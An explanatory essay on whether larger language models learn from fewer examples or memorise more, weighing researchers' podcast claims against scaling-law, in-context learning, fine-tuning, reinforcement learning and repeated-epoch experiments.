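# Scale and generalisation: whether larger models learn more sample-efficiently or memorise more

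## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

A neural network is a program that computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers from examples. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, have grown to around a trillion parameters, and larger ones generally do better. Researchers disagree about what the extra parameters do.

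In the May 2025 podcast interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, why developers must prepare special training for every skill they want a model to have. Bricken replied that larger models learn "more sample-efficiently with fewer demos", and that today's models are probably still smaller than the human brain. Douglas added that larger models share more of their inner workings across languages, while smaller ones keep separate neurons for each. He found this striking because a larger model has more room to keep languages separate.

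Bricken's explanation was that a model with too few parameters has to fit what it learns into limited space, so if training rewards it only for imitation, it is less likely to have room for broad generalisations. He said the field knows that larger models learn from fewer examples, but cited no experiment. He relied partly on the reputation of GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model whose writing people admired, which is an impression rather than a measurement. Douglas said that nobody has evidence of models learning as efficiently as people do.

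Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had explained the size of models differently in July 2024. He wrote that models are so large because developers train them wastefully, making them "memorize the internet", in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog. Karpathy compared training to a closed-book exam in which the candidate gets the first few words of an arbitrary web page and must recite the rest.

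Karpathy's fullest statement came in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that in training a model picks up both knowledge and procedures for solving problems, and that the two are unrelated. He would keep the procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core", and remove much of the knowledge. A core of about a billion parameters might be enough to hold a sensible conversation, notice when it lacked a fact and look the fact up. It would still need some basic schooling, since a model that looks up everything cannot think through much on its own. Present models are bigger, on his account, because the average page in their training data is junk, and compressing it is mostly memorisation. He also thinks the memory does harm. When he was writing nanochat, a small chatbot program with an unusual design, AI coding assistants kept misreading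 it because, he said, they had "too much memory" of how such code usually looks (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Karpathy still held the view in 2026. In No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, he said it should be possible to build much smaller, specialised models that keep the core, though he admitted he had seen little of this so far. He joined Anthropic that May (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic for research*), so the dispute does not divide neatly by company.

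Other writers doubt that a core of this kind can exist. Goedecke suggests in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that good reasoning may need broad abstractions that do not fit in a small model, and that a technique may depend on the concrete cases the model learned it from. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that the idea will fail because knowledge is integral to thinking.

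Two papers from 2026 bear on this idea. *HRM-Text* (2026) presents a compact model that did well on mathematics tests after training on only 40 billion distinct tokens (words or parts of words), and suggests that reasoning can be separated from factual storage. That model cannot look anything up. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a small model that reasons first, then sends a question to an outside model when it lacks a piece of knowledge. For a small model with 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts from 34.2% to 51.8%. The same paper reports that larger models make better use of the outside information. This gives Goedecke's doubt some support, because supplying facts should close the gap if facts were all that a small model lacked.

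### How training works

A language model's only task in basic training is to predict the next token of a text. Its parameters, which set how strongly each unit of the network acts on others, start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Training then repeats one step an enormous number of times. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 50,000 of them. The training program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody programs in rules of grammar or arithmetic, so if the model learns one, it is because the rule helped it predict.

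Loss is the average error in these predictions, and lower is better. The usual measure for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, 50% gives 0.7, and 100% gives 0. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how regularly loss falls as developers add parameters, data and computing power, with the points lying along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. A model can lower its loss on the training text by finding a rule or by storing the text, and the line does not distinguish between the two.

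### Fifty sums out of a hundred

There are 100 sums of two digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. Suppose a researcher trains a model on 50 of them, chosen at random. The other 50, which the model never sees during training, are the held-out data.

A pure memoriser stores a table of the 50 answers it saw. If a sum such as 5 + 9 is not in the table, it can only guess. Its best guess is 9, the most common answer, which is right for ten of the 100 sums, so it will get about 5 of the 50 held-out sums right. A generaliser has learned to add and gets all 50 right. Both models score 50 out of 50 on the sums they trained on, with a loss close to zero, so we can't use the training score to distinguish them.

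There are many cases between memorising the table and learning to add. A model might have memorised the table and learned one rule, that order makes no difference. It can then answer 5 + 9 whenever 9 + 5 is in the table. By guessing the rest, it gets about half of the held-out sums right without being able to add.

| What the model has learned | Correct on the 50 seen sums | Correct on the 50 held-out sums |
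|---|---|---|
| A table, and "9" for everything else | 50 | about 5 |
| The table, plus "order makes no difference" | 50 | about 25 |
| Addition | 50 | 50 |

Generalisation means correct behaviour on cases that were not in the training data. It is hard to measure because, as the middle row shows, a held-out case can be a near copy of a training case. To rule out the trick of reversing the order of the numbers, the researcher would have to hold out both 5 + 9 and 9 + 5.

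Sample efficiency is how few examples a model needs to reach a given level on held-out data. If one model needs 20 sums to get 90% of the held-out ones right and another needs 40, the first is twice as sample-efficient at this task. People set a high standard. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person takes in some 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, against tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model. An "example" can mean either text that a model reads while learning from scratch or a demonstration of a new job for a model that already knows a great deal. Bricken was answering a question about new jobs, and a result about training from scratch does not necessarily apply to them.

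Memorisation covers only what a model has stored beyond what general patterns would let it predict. A correct answer to a sum from the training set does not prove memorisation, because a model that can add would give the same answer. But if the training set contains a misprint, such as 3 + 4 = 8, a model that gives that answer has stored the item, because no rule of addition leads to 8. Random strings can be used as the same test in text. Karpathy told Patel that a model can recite a meaningless sequence after training on it once or twice, which no person could do after a single reading. He was comparing models with people, which leaves open whether large models do this more than small ones. Researchers call it verbatim memorisation when a model can reproduce a training passage word for word.

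Overfitting means improving on the training data while getting worse on held-out data. A model that stores the misprint 3 + 4 = 8 as a single exception loses little held-out accuracy. If it instead changes its whole method of adding to fit the misprint, so that 3 + 5 comes out as 9, its training score rises while its held-out score falls.

A model's capacity is the amount it can store, which researchers measure in bits. An answer with 19 possible values, 0 to 18, takes at most 4.2 bits, so the table of 50 sums takes about 210. There are 10,000 sums for numbers of up to two digits, and a table of half of them would be more than a hundred times as big, while the rule for adding would hardly grow. The training data of real models can also be too large to store. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of parameters for each of the 15 trillion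 tokens in its training data. It cannot have stored everything, and Karpathy calls what remains a hazy recollection.

The two camps disagree about what happens when a model is short of room. Karpathy argues that people find patterns because they are bad at memorising, so a model with less memory might do the same. Bricken argues that a model with too little room cannot form the patterns. Judging by the sums, either could be right, depending on the size of the rule. If the rule fits and the full table does not, a tight limit pushes the model towards the rule. If the rule itself is too big, the model can only store part of the table and guess the rest. The two also had different models in mind. Bricken meant larger and smaller versions of today's models, while Karpathy meant a small model that does not exist yet, trained on far cleaner data.

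Researchers study a model's internal activity as well as its output. The basic unit of that activity is the feature, a pattern that stands for a recognisable concept. Bricken described to Patel a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. It becomes active for text about the bridge and for a picture of it. When researchers kept it permanently on, the model described itself as the bridge. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together produce an output. In a model that adds, one feature might stand for "the last digit is 4" and another for "the total is near 15", and a circuit would combine them to give 14.

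Several circuits can produce the same output. Bricken gave the example of a request for help with a bomb, where one path leads directly from the word "bomb" to a refusal and another passes through the recognition that the request is harmful. He also said that larger models have a crisper "lookup table" for sums like 5 + 9. Memorised sums can support generalisation, as when a child who knows the one-digit sums by heart uses them to add long numbers she has never seen. Because generalisation relies partly on storage, it is misleading to treat memorisation and generalisation as simple opposites.

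### Three claims

The dispute runs together three claims about size:

1. Larger models need fewer examples.
2. Larger models store more of their data.
3. Larger models' answers depend more on what they stored.

Bricken asserted that larger models need fewer examples. Karpathy's 2024 post was about storage, and his later complaint that models rely too much on their knowledge was about dependence, though it concerned language models in general. A model can both need fewer examples and store more. For example, a large model could work out addition from 20 sums and still permanently store the misprint 3 + 4 = 8. Storing answers also doesn't mean that a model depends on them, since it could store the whole table of 50 answers and still calculate each sum afresh.

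To find out whether larger models need fewer examples, a researcher trains models of several sizes on 10 sums, then 20, then 30, and scores each on the same held-out sums. With ordinary text, the researcher can similarly fix each model's size and vary the number of tokens, a method Weng describes. Another design mixes an invented task into ordinary text at a known frequency. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* reports on one such study, whose tasks included modular addition, where only the remainder after a division counts. In all these designs, the models being compared must have the same data budget, which is the amount of training data each one gets. Comparing a company's large model with its small one is poor evidence when the large one was also trained on more data.

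To test memorisation, researchers use items that no rule predicts. They insert misprints or random strings into the training data and count how many the model reproduces. Or they use the test Karpathy described as an exam, in which they give the model the opening of a training passage and check whether it continues the passage word for word.

Testing whether a model's answer depends on a particular training example requires changing the training data. For instance, researchers could remove 9 + 5 = 14 from the training set, retrain the model, and ask it for 5 + 9. The answer will stay the same if the model adds, but change if it relied on the stored sum. Retraining a large language model for every document would cost far too much, so researchers instead estimate how much each training document pushed the model towards a particular answer.

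## How many examples small and large models need

The oldest evidence that larger models need fewer examples comes from learning curves, which plot a model's loss against the amount of text it has trained on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports these curves for models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens. The smallest model that could reach a given loss needed almost 100 times as many tokens as a very large one.

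The researchers measured loss on held-out pages and on books and Wikipedia articles, which none of the models had trained on. As models grew, loss on the books and articles fell in parallel with loss on the held-out pages, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. So the larger models had learned more than the quirks of pages popular on Reddit.

The curves were flawed because Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule of parameter adjustments for every model, however much text it was going to read. Training makes large adjustments at first and smaller ones towards the end, which lets the model settle. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, pointed out that a loss measured halfway through a run is therefore too high, because a run planned to end there would already have settled. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million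 to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and matched the schedule to the length of each run.

This changed the advice on how to use computing power. For a tenfold increase, the 2020 paper recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. The 2022 paper recommended increasing both by the same factor. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the same amount of computing power, it outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

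### The 2022 formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these extra losses, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They apply when a model trains on each piece of text about once, and repeated passes over a limited text need a separate treatment.

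The target loss in this example is 2.20, which a model would score if it gave the correct token a probability of 11% every time. With 1 billion parameters, N^0.34 is about 1,148, so the model's limited size adds 406.4/1,148 = 0.354 to its loss. Adding E gives a floor of 2.044, which the loss approaches but never gets below, however much text the model is trained on. The data term can then be at most 2.20 − 2.044 = 0.156, and solving 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.156 gives about 1.64 trillion tokens.

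With 10 billion parameters, limited size adds only 0.162 to the loss, which puts the floor at 1.852. That leaves 0.348 for the data term, so 93 billion tokens are enough. The larger model needs about an eighteenth as much text as the smaller one, but it does ten times as much computation per token, so it uses only about 43% less computation in total.

The ratio of eighteen depends heavily on the target:

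| Target loss | Tokens needed, 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed, 10 billion parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 2.5 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.9 |
| 2.50 | 36 billion | 10 billion | 3.5 |
| 2.20 | 1.64 trillion | 93 billion | 18 |
| 2.00 | out of reach | 2.0 trillion | none |

The smaller and larger models need nearly the same number of examples to reach an easy target loss. As the target approaches the lowest loss the smaller model can reach, the ratio of the examples it needs to those the larger model needs grows without limit. A figure like "a hundred times more sample-efficient" therefore means little without the loss at which it was measured.

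Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph, reading each loss from the colour of its dot, and found that the formula with its published constants fitted them badly. One cause was that the original paper rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other, which the original team confirmed, was that the program fitting the constants stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

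With these values, the larger model needs 72 billion tokens to reach 2.20, close to the earlier answer. The smaller model needs 26 trillion instead of 1.64 trillion, because its floor has moved up to 2.174, just below the target. Even that figure is uncertain. The standard error on E is 0.03, which is larger than the gap between the floor and the target, so it is unclear from the data whether a model of this size would ever reach 2.20.

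The floor also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to runs on C4, a different collection of web pages. Its constants put the floor of a model with 1 billion parameters at about 2.22, so a model of that size can't reach the target on C4. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits its own data well but becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates to larger amounts of computing power. The smaller model's 1.64 trillion tokens are already an extrapolation, since the longest runs used to fit the formula had about 500 billion.

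Every set of constants still gives the smaller model a higher minimum loss, so the larger model can reach some losses that the smaller one cannot. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) separate what a small model would learn with more text from what it would miss even with unlimited text, and trace the permanent gap to rare and complex tasks.

### What each further token adds

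Under the 2022 formula, an extra token lowers the loss by the same amount in both models, because the data term, B/D^b, does not contain N. Going from 100 to 200 billion tokens takes the smaller model from 2.386 to 2.325 and the larger one from 2.193 to 2.133, a drop of about 0.06 in each case. The larger model's loss is about 0.19 lower at every number of tokens, so it reaches any given loss with fewer tokens even though it gains no more from each one.

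The 18-fold saving therefore supports the claim that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, but not the claim that they learn more per token. It does not refute the second claim either, because the equal gain per token follows from an assumption that Hoffmann and colleagues made on theoretical grounds. They assumed that the data term does not depend on model size, and then fitted the constants.

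The formula of Kaplan and colleagues is built differently:

L = [(Nc/N)^0.74 + Dc/D]^0.103

Nc and Dc are constants, about 64 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Here the two terms interact, because the power outside the brackets applies to their sum. Shrinking the data term hardly changes the sum when the model is small, because the size term is much larger, but it matters more when the model is large. Doubling the data from 10 to 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.046 at 1 billion parameters, but by only 0.013 at 100 million.

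The contradiction is only apparent, because the formula applies to models trained on a limited collection of text. The researchers trained each model until its held-out loss stopped improving, so D is the size of the collection. For models trained on plentiful text, the same paper has another formula, which adds a term for model size to a term for the number of training steps. The 2020 and 2022 papers agree on this additive form.

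Any formula that predicts loss by adding a size term to a data term implies that an extra token lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. Researchers at Meta tested this assumption in *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, August 2026), using 404 training runs with up to 6.4 billion parameters and 512 billion tokens. They found that the gain from an extra token changed with model size across the whole grid of runs, mostly in the larger models' favour, but the effect was small. They estimated that the gain grows roughly as N^0.07, where N is model size, so a model ten times as large learns about 17% more from the next token.

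Their own formula raises the sum of the two terms to an adjustable exponent k, L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k. Setting k = 1 gives the 2022 formula. Letting k vary cut the average error in predicting models larger than those in the fit from 1.48% to 0.47%. So larger models learn somewhat more per token, but most of the 18-fold saving comes from their lower loss floor.

Both models start with random parameters, so their initial loss is about the same, roughly 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If the larger model is later ahead by 0.19, it must have learned more from the tokens it had read by then. Under an additive formula, it can only have gained that lead in the earliest part of training, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of their fit because the curves are irregular there. The larger model has therefore learned more per token on average over a whole run, but the formulas differ on whether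 it would also learn more from the next token.

The curves show that larger models are more sample-efficient in pretraining, but not why. Reciting passages cannot be the main explanation, because the models in the 2022 study saw most of their text about once, so they were mostly predicting passages they had not seen before. But a stored fact can still lower the loss on any later page that mentions it. Someone who agrees with Karpathy that most of a model's bulk is memory could therefore accept every curve here and argue that larger models have a lower minimum loss because they have more memory.

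### Examples in the prompt

Bricken's remark to Patel was about new tasks, which a model can learn in several ways after its basic training, or pre-training. The easiest is to put some solved examples in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. This doesn't change the model's parameters. Researchers call this method in-context learning, or few-shot learning when there are only a handful of examples.

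In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 and compared its smaller and larger versions on 42 benchmarks. Scores without examples rose steadily with model size. Scores with examples, typically 10 to 100, rose faster, and Brown and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at in-context learning.

However, a model can benefit from examples without learning anything new from them. If the prompt contains film reviews marked "positive" and "negative", a model that already knows those words only has to recognise the kind of task. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) changed the labels to separate this recognition from learning from the examples. They tested several families of models from OpenAI and Google on up to seven classification tasks, usually with 16 examples of each class in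 the prompt.

One test reversed the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was marked "negative", but scored answers against the true labels. A model that normally gets 80% right should drop to 20% if it follows the reversed examples perfectly and stay at 80% if it ignores them. Small models' scores barely changed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had largely adopted the reversed rule, and Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. No version of the original GPT-3, including the one with 175 billion parameters, scored clearly below 50%, the level of guessing.

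The other test replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so the models could learn the rule only from the examples. Small models lost far more accuracy than large ones. Adding examples also helped large models more, the result closest to Bricken's claim. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did about as well as guessing with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and much better with 540 billion.

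These results also bear on whether larger models rely more on what they have stored. In the reversed-label test, the large models stopped relying on what they had learned in training when the prompt contradicted it, while the small models continued to rely on it. The PaLM results are the clearest evidence of the effect of size, because the three PaLM models had the same training data. The OpenAI models differ in more than size, and the sizes of some are not public.

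Later training can undo the effect. Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, did better than PaLM with meaningless labels. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 9.6 percentage points and nearly matched a plain PaLM almost eight times as large. But no version of Flan-PaLM followed reversed labels better than guessing would. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested the LLaMa and Falcon models and found that they usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones. Models therefore still rely partly on prior knowledge and do not treat the prompt as they would a fresh training set.

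A recent comparison points the other way on size. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) measured how much examples in the prompt improve the scores of three Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. On SIB-200, a test of sorting sentences by topic, the benefit shrank as the models grew:

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIB-200 | +37.3 points | +35.0 | +14.7 |
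| Outcomes of legal cases | +9.7 points | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The paper's explanation is that larger Qwen models extract less task-relevant information from the examples, and a measurement of the models' internal activity fits this. A more mundane possibility is that a larger model understands the task without examples and so has less to gain from them. Wei and colleagues removed that advantage by using meaningless labels, but it remains when the labels are ordinary. Both results can be right, because larger models may be better at learning an arbitrary new rule from a prompt and still gain less from examples of a task they already partly know.

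### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task, and this time the parameters change. It is probably closest to the demonstrations Patel was asking about.

The most controlled comparison of sizes comes from Baseten, which provides infrastructure for AI models. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion, each on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. Given the same examples, larger models ended at a lower loss on every task, in both families.

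They then tripled the number of examples for the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The loss fell in every experiment, and how much the extra examples helped depended mostly on the dataset, not on the size of the model. Much as in pre-training, the larger model's loss starts lower and stays lower, but the gap doesn't widen as examples are added. The largest model is only 3.5 times the size of the smallest, so a weak effect like the 17% per tenfold increase would be hard to see.

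*FACET* (2026) reports a similar result for longer, more practical tasks. It fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on the same 1,200 records of successfully completed command-line tasks and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of such tasks.

| Parameters | Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Gain relative to starting score | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 17.60 | 24.72 | 7.12 | 40.5% | 8.6% |
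| 9 billion | 27.34 | 35.58 | 8.24 | 30.1% | 11.3% |
| 27 billion | 40.82 | 47.57 | 6.75 | 16.5% | 11.4% |

With the same 1,200 examples, the middle model gained the most points, the smallest improved most relative to its starting score, and the largest eliminated the greatest share of its failures, by a very small margin. None of these measures is obviously the right one, so the results could support naming any of the three as the model that learned most. The table does show that a model almost seven times as large did not get dramatically more from the same demonstrations.

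The largest model is still the most sample-efficient by the definition of the term, but simply because pre-training had already taken it past the smaller models' level. It scored 40.82 before seeing any of the examples, which is higher than the smaller models scored after seeing all of them.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model gets problems without worked solutions. In the version most relevant here, it writes a group of answers to each problem, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training adjusts the parameters to make the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

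Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran this on mathematics problems with seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and scored them on 500 held-out problems. This is the strongest evidence after pre-training that larger models learn more per example. The share of held-out problems that a model fails shrinks roughly as 1/D^k, where D is the number of training problems. The exponent k, which measures how fast the model learns, grows with size:

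k = K/(1 + N₀/N)

K is the limit that k approaches as models grow, and N₀ is the model size at which k reaches half of K. One of the paper's fits, for models without prior instruction training, has K = 0.135 and N₀ = 11.5 billion parameters. With those values, doubling the number of training problems removes 0.4% of the failures of the smallest model, 3.5% at 7 billion parameters, 6.6% at 32 billion and 7.7% at 72 billion. The limit for a model of any size would be about 9%. Increasing model size therefore makes a large difference among small models, but most of the gain has been reached by 32 billion parameters. The same form of equation also fit Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

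The result is less simple in an appendix to the paper, where the researchers fitted another curve to the first 30% of each run. This curve has separate numbers for the total a model can gain from the training and how many problems it needs to get half of that gain.

| Parameters | Total gain within reach, in percentage points | Problems needed for half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 7.3 | 5,110 |
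| 7 billion | 18.8 | 3,726 |
| 14 billion | 25.2 | 4,555 |
| 32 billion | 32.8 | 3,576 |
| 72 billion | 30.8 | 5,862 |

The number of problems in the last column does not fall steadily with model size, and the largest model needs the most. The achievable gain grows with size up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models improve more per problem because their achievable gain is larger and they reach it in about the same number of problems. The researchers treat this curve as exploratory.

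Differences in starting ability are also a confound that is hard to remove. If all the answers in a group are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A small model that rarely solves a problem therefore gets fewer usable lessons from the same list, however well it can learn from them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows how much this matters while holding size constant. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters initially produced the behaviour that the researchers wanted 3.9% of the time, and a version of it with suitable fine-tuning did so 26.6% of the time. Only the fine-tuned version learned the behaviour when the reward was sparse, but both got above 85% with denser rewards, which give more frequent feedback. Starting ability can therefore make one model look like a fast learner and another of the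 same size look unable to learn. It probably explains part of the larger models' advantage in the mathematics experiment, but nobody has yet measured how much.

Models that learned faster did not generalise more broadly. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the gains carried over to other mathematics tests but hardly at all to programming or science questions, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles as training went on. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared models of different sizes after reinforcement learning and found no clear tendency for larger ones to carry their gains into new fields. Several carried over less than smaller models from the same family. The researchers attributed this to larger models overfitting more effectively to the fields they had trained on.

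## Larger models trained on a fixed, small amount of text

The learning curves so far come mostly from models trained on each piece of text about once. When developers have plenty of computing power but little text, they train on the same text in several passes, called epochs. This is likely to become more common. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3%, while the computing power used for pre-training quadruples.

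From the second pass on, a model can lower its loss by recognising a passage and recalling how it continues, which doesn't help on held-out text. A larger model has more capacity to do this. Patel's figure for Llama 3 was 0.07 bits of parameters per training token, counting 16 bits per parameter. The largest model that Kim and colleagues trained had 1.4 billion parameters for 200 million tokens, or 112 bits per token by the same count. Specifying a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most 16 bits, so this model could probably store its whole training text even if it could use only a fraction of its bits. A larger model might therefore start overfitting after fewer passes.

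*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) is the standard reference on repeated text. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026), training for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as using the same amount of new text. Further epochs still brought meaningful gains up to about 16, and the gains ended at about 40. The 2023 formula treats each extra epoch as worth less than the one before, so the predicted loss can level off but can't rise through repetition alone. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 team excluded most of its overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

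The 2023 paper also advised developers with limited text to choose smaller models and more passes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, traced this advice to a poor baseline. The 2023 team had taken its constants for single-pass training from another group's runs, and those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the team's own single-pass runs. Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to the team's own runs. The new constants explained 99% of the variation and reversed the advice, favouring larger models and fewer passes.

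### The effect of stronger weight decay

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing power. They measured loss on about 4 million held-out tokens.

They began with ordinary settings, choosing the best number of epochs and training step size for each model. Making the model almost ten times as large lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did slightly worse than the one with 600 million. The gap was only about 0.02, but the larger model also did worse when they repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. When they trained all four models for four epochs, the loss on the training text kept falling with size while the held-out loss rose, a sign of overfitting. Another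 possible cause of the largest model's worse result is that it had only 16 layers, against 24 in the next largest, because of a default in their software.

The ordinary settings included a weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay is a rule that shrinks every parameter a little at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it back up, so the rule should favour patterns that recur in many passages over the details of one. The researchers then searched for the best weight decay for each size, together with the best step size and number of epochs:

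| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, the loss fell with each increase in model size, following the curve 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is in billions of parameters. The curve gives a loss of roughly 3.8 for the smallest model and 3.47 for the largest. The best model with ordinary settings had a loss of 3.75. The largest model did as well as the ordinary method would have with about twice as much text.

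Whether a larger model did better or worse on the same text therefore depended on how the researchers trained it. Weight decay had to be strong and also suit the model's size. When they found the best value for the smallest model, 0.8, and used it for all four, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. Comparing models with the same settings can thus put the larger ones at a disadvantage.

The curve predicts a value of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. This value is less certain than the trend because the curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only four points. Repeating the runs with different random seeds changed it by at most 0.02. If this value is about right, a model with 1.4 billion parameters already achieves most of what a single model can gain from size on this text.

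Combining several models into an ensemble lowered the loss further. The researchers trained each model separately, with its own random starting point and order of text, and averaged the models' predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. The predicted loss was 3.27 as the number of models of this size grew without limit, and 3.17 as both the number and the size of the models did. The ordinary method would need about five times as much text to reach 3.17. One explanation the researchers cite is that text often contains several clues to the same answer. A single model tends to rely on one of these clues, and models trained separately pick up different ones by chance.

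A small model could also keep most of this gain. The researchers had an ensemble of eight models (2.4 billion parameters in total) write new text, then trained a fresh 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of its size trained in the normal way. Even when a single 300-million-parameter model with a loss of 3.71 wrote the new text, a fresh model of the same size reached 3.44.

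These results complicate Bricken's explanation that small models lack the room for broad generalisations. The model with 300 million parameters had room for nearly everything the ensemble had learned from the 200 million tokens, but it didn't learn as much through ordinary training. A model of that size may not have room for everything there is to learn from the trillions of tokens used to train a commercial model, which contain far more.

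### Parameters per token

Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters to measure the cost of repetition. They took the loss that a model would have reached if every pass had brought new text, and added a penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P × (epochs − 1) × N/U

where N is the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens and P a constant that they fitted. With ordinary weight decay, P is 0.023. For eight epochs on 100 million tokens, the penalty is about 0.08 for a model with 50 million parameters and 0.8 for one with 500 million. A version with four constants fits the runs better and makes the larger model's penalty about 22 times the smaller one's. Raising weight decay to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. The stronger setting has a cost too, because it made models worse when they read everything only once.

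Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, show the same effect without weight decay. They trained eight models on the same billion tokens for up to 64 epochs. Held-out loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. The three smallest models, with up to 59 million parameters, had not clearly started to overfit after 64 epochs.

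This result depended on the amount of text per parameter. When Chai and Xiong increased the text in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs on web pages stayed at about four for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In a third design, they gave each model 20 training tokens per parameter and drew half of them from a small set of text repeated eight times. This repetition harmed the largest model about a third less than it harmed the smallest. Larger models therefore suffered more, equally or less from repetition, depending on what the researchers held constant.

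Sedova and colleagues at Apple trained models with 101 to 805 million parameters on a limited amount of German text mixed with plentiful English text. With 100 million German tokens, the larger models began to overfit earlier, but by then they had reached a lower loss on held-out German than the smaller models ever did. The new English text seems to have protected the models against overfitting, since they could train on the scarce text up to 15 or 20 times before it stopped helping.

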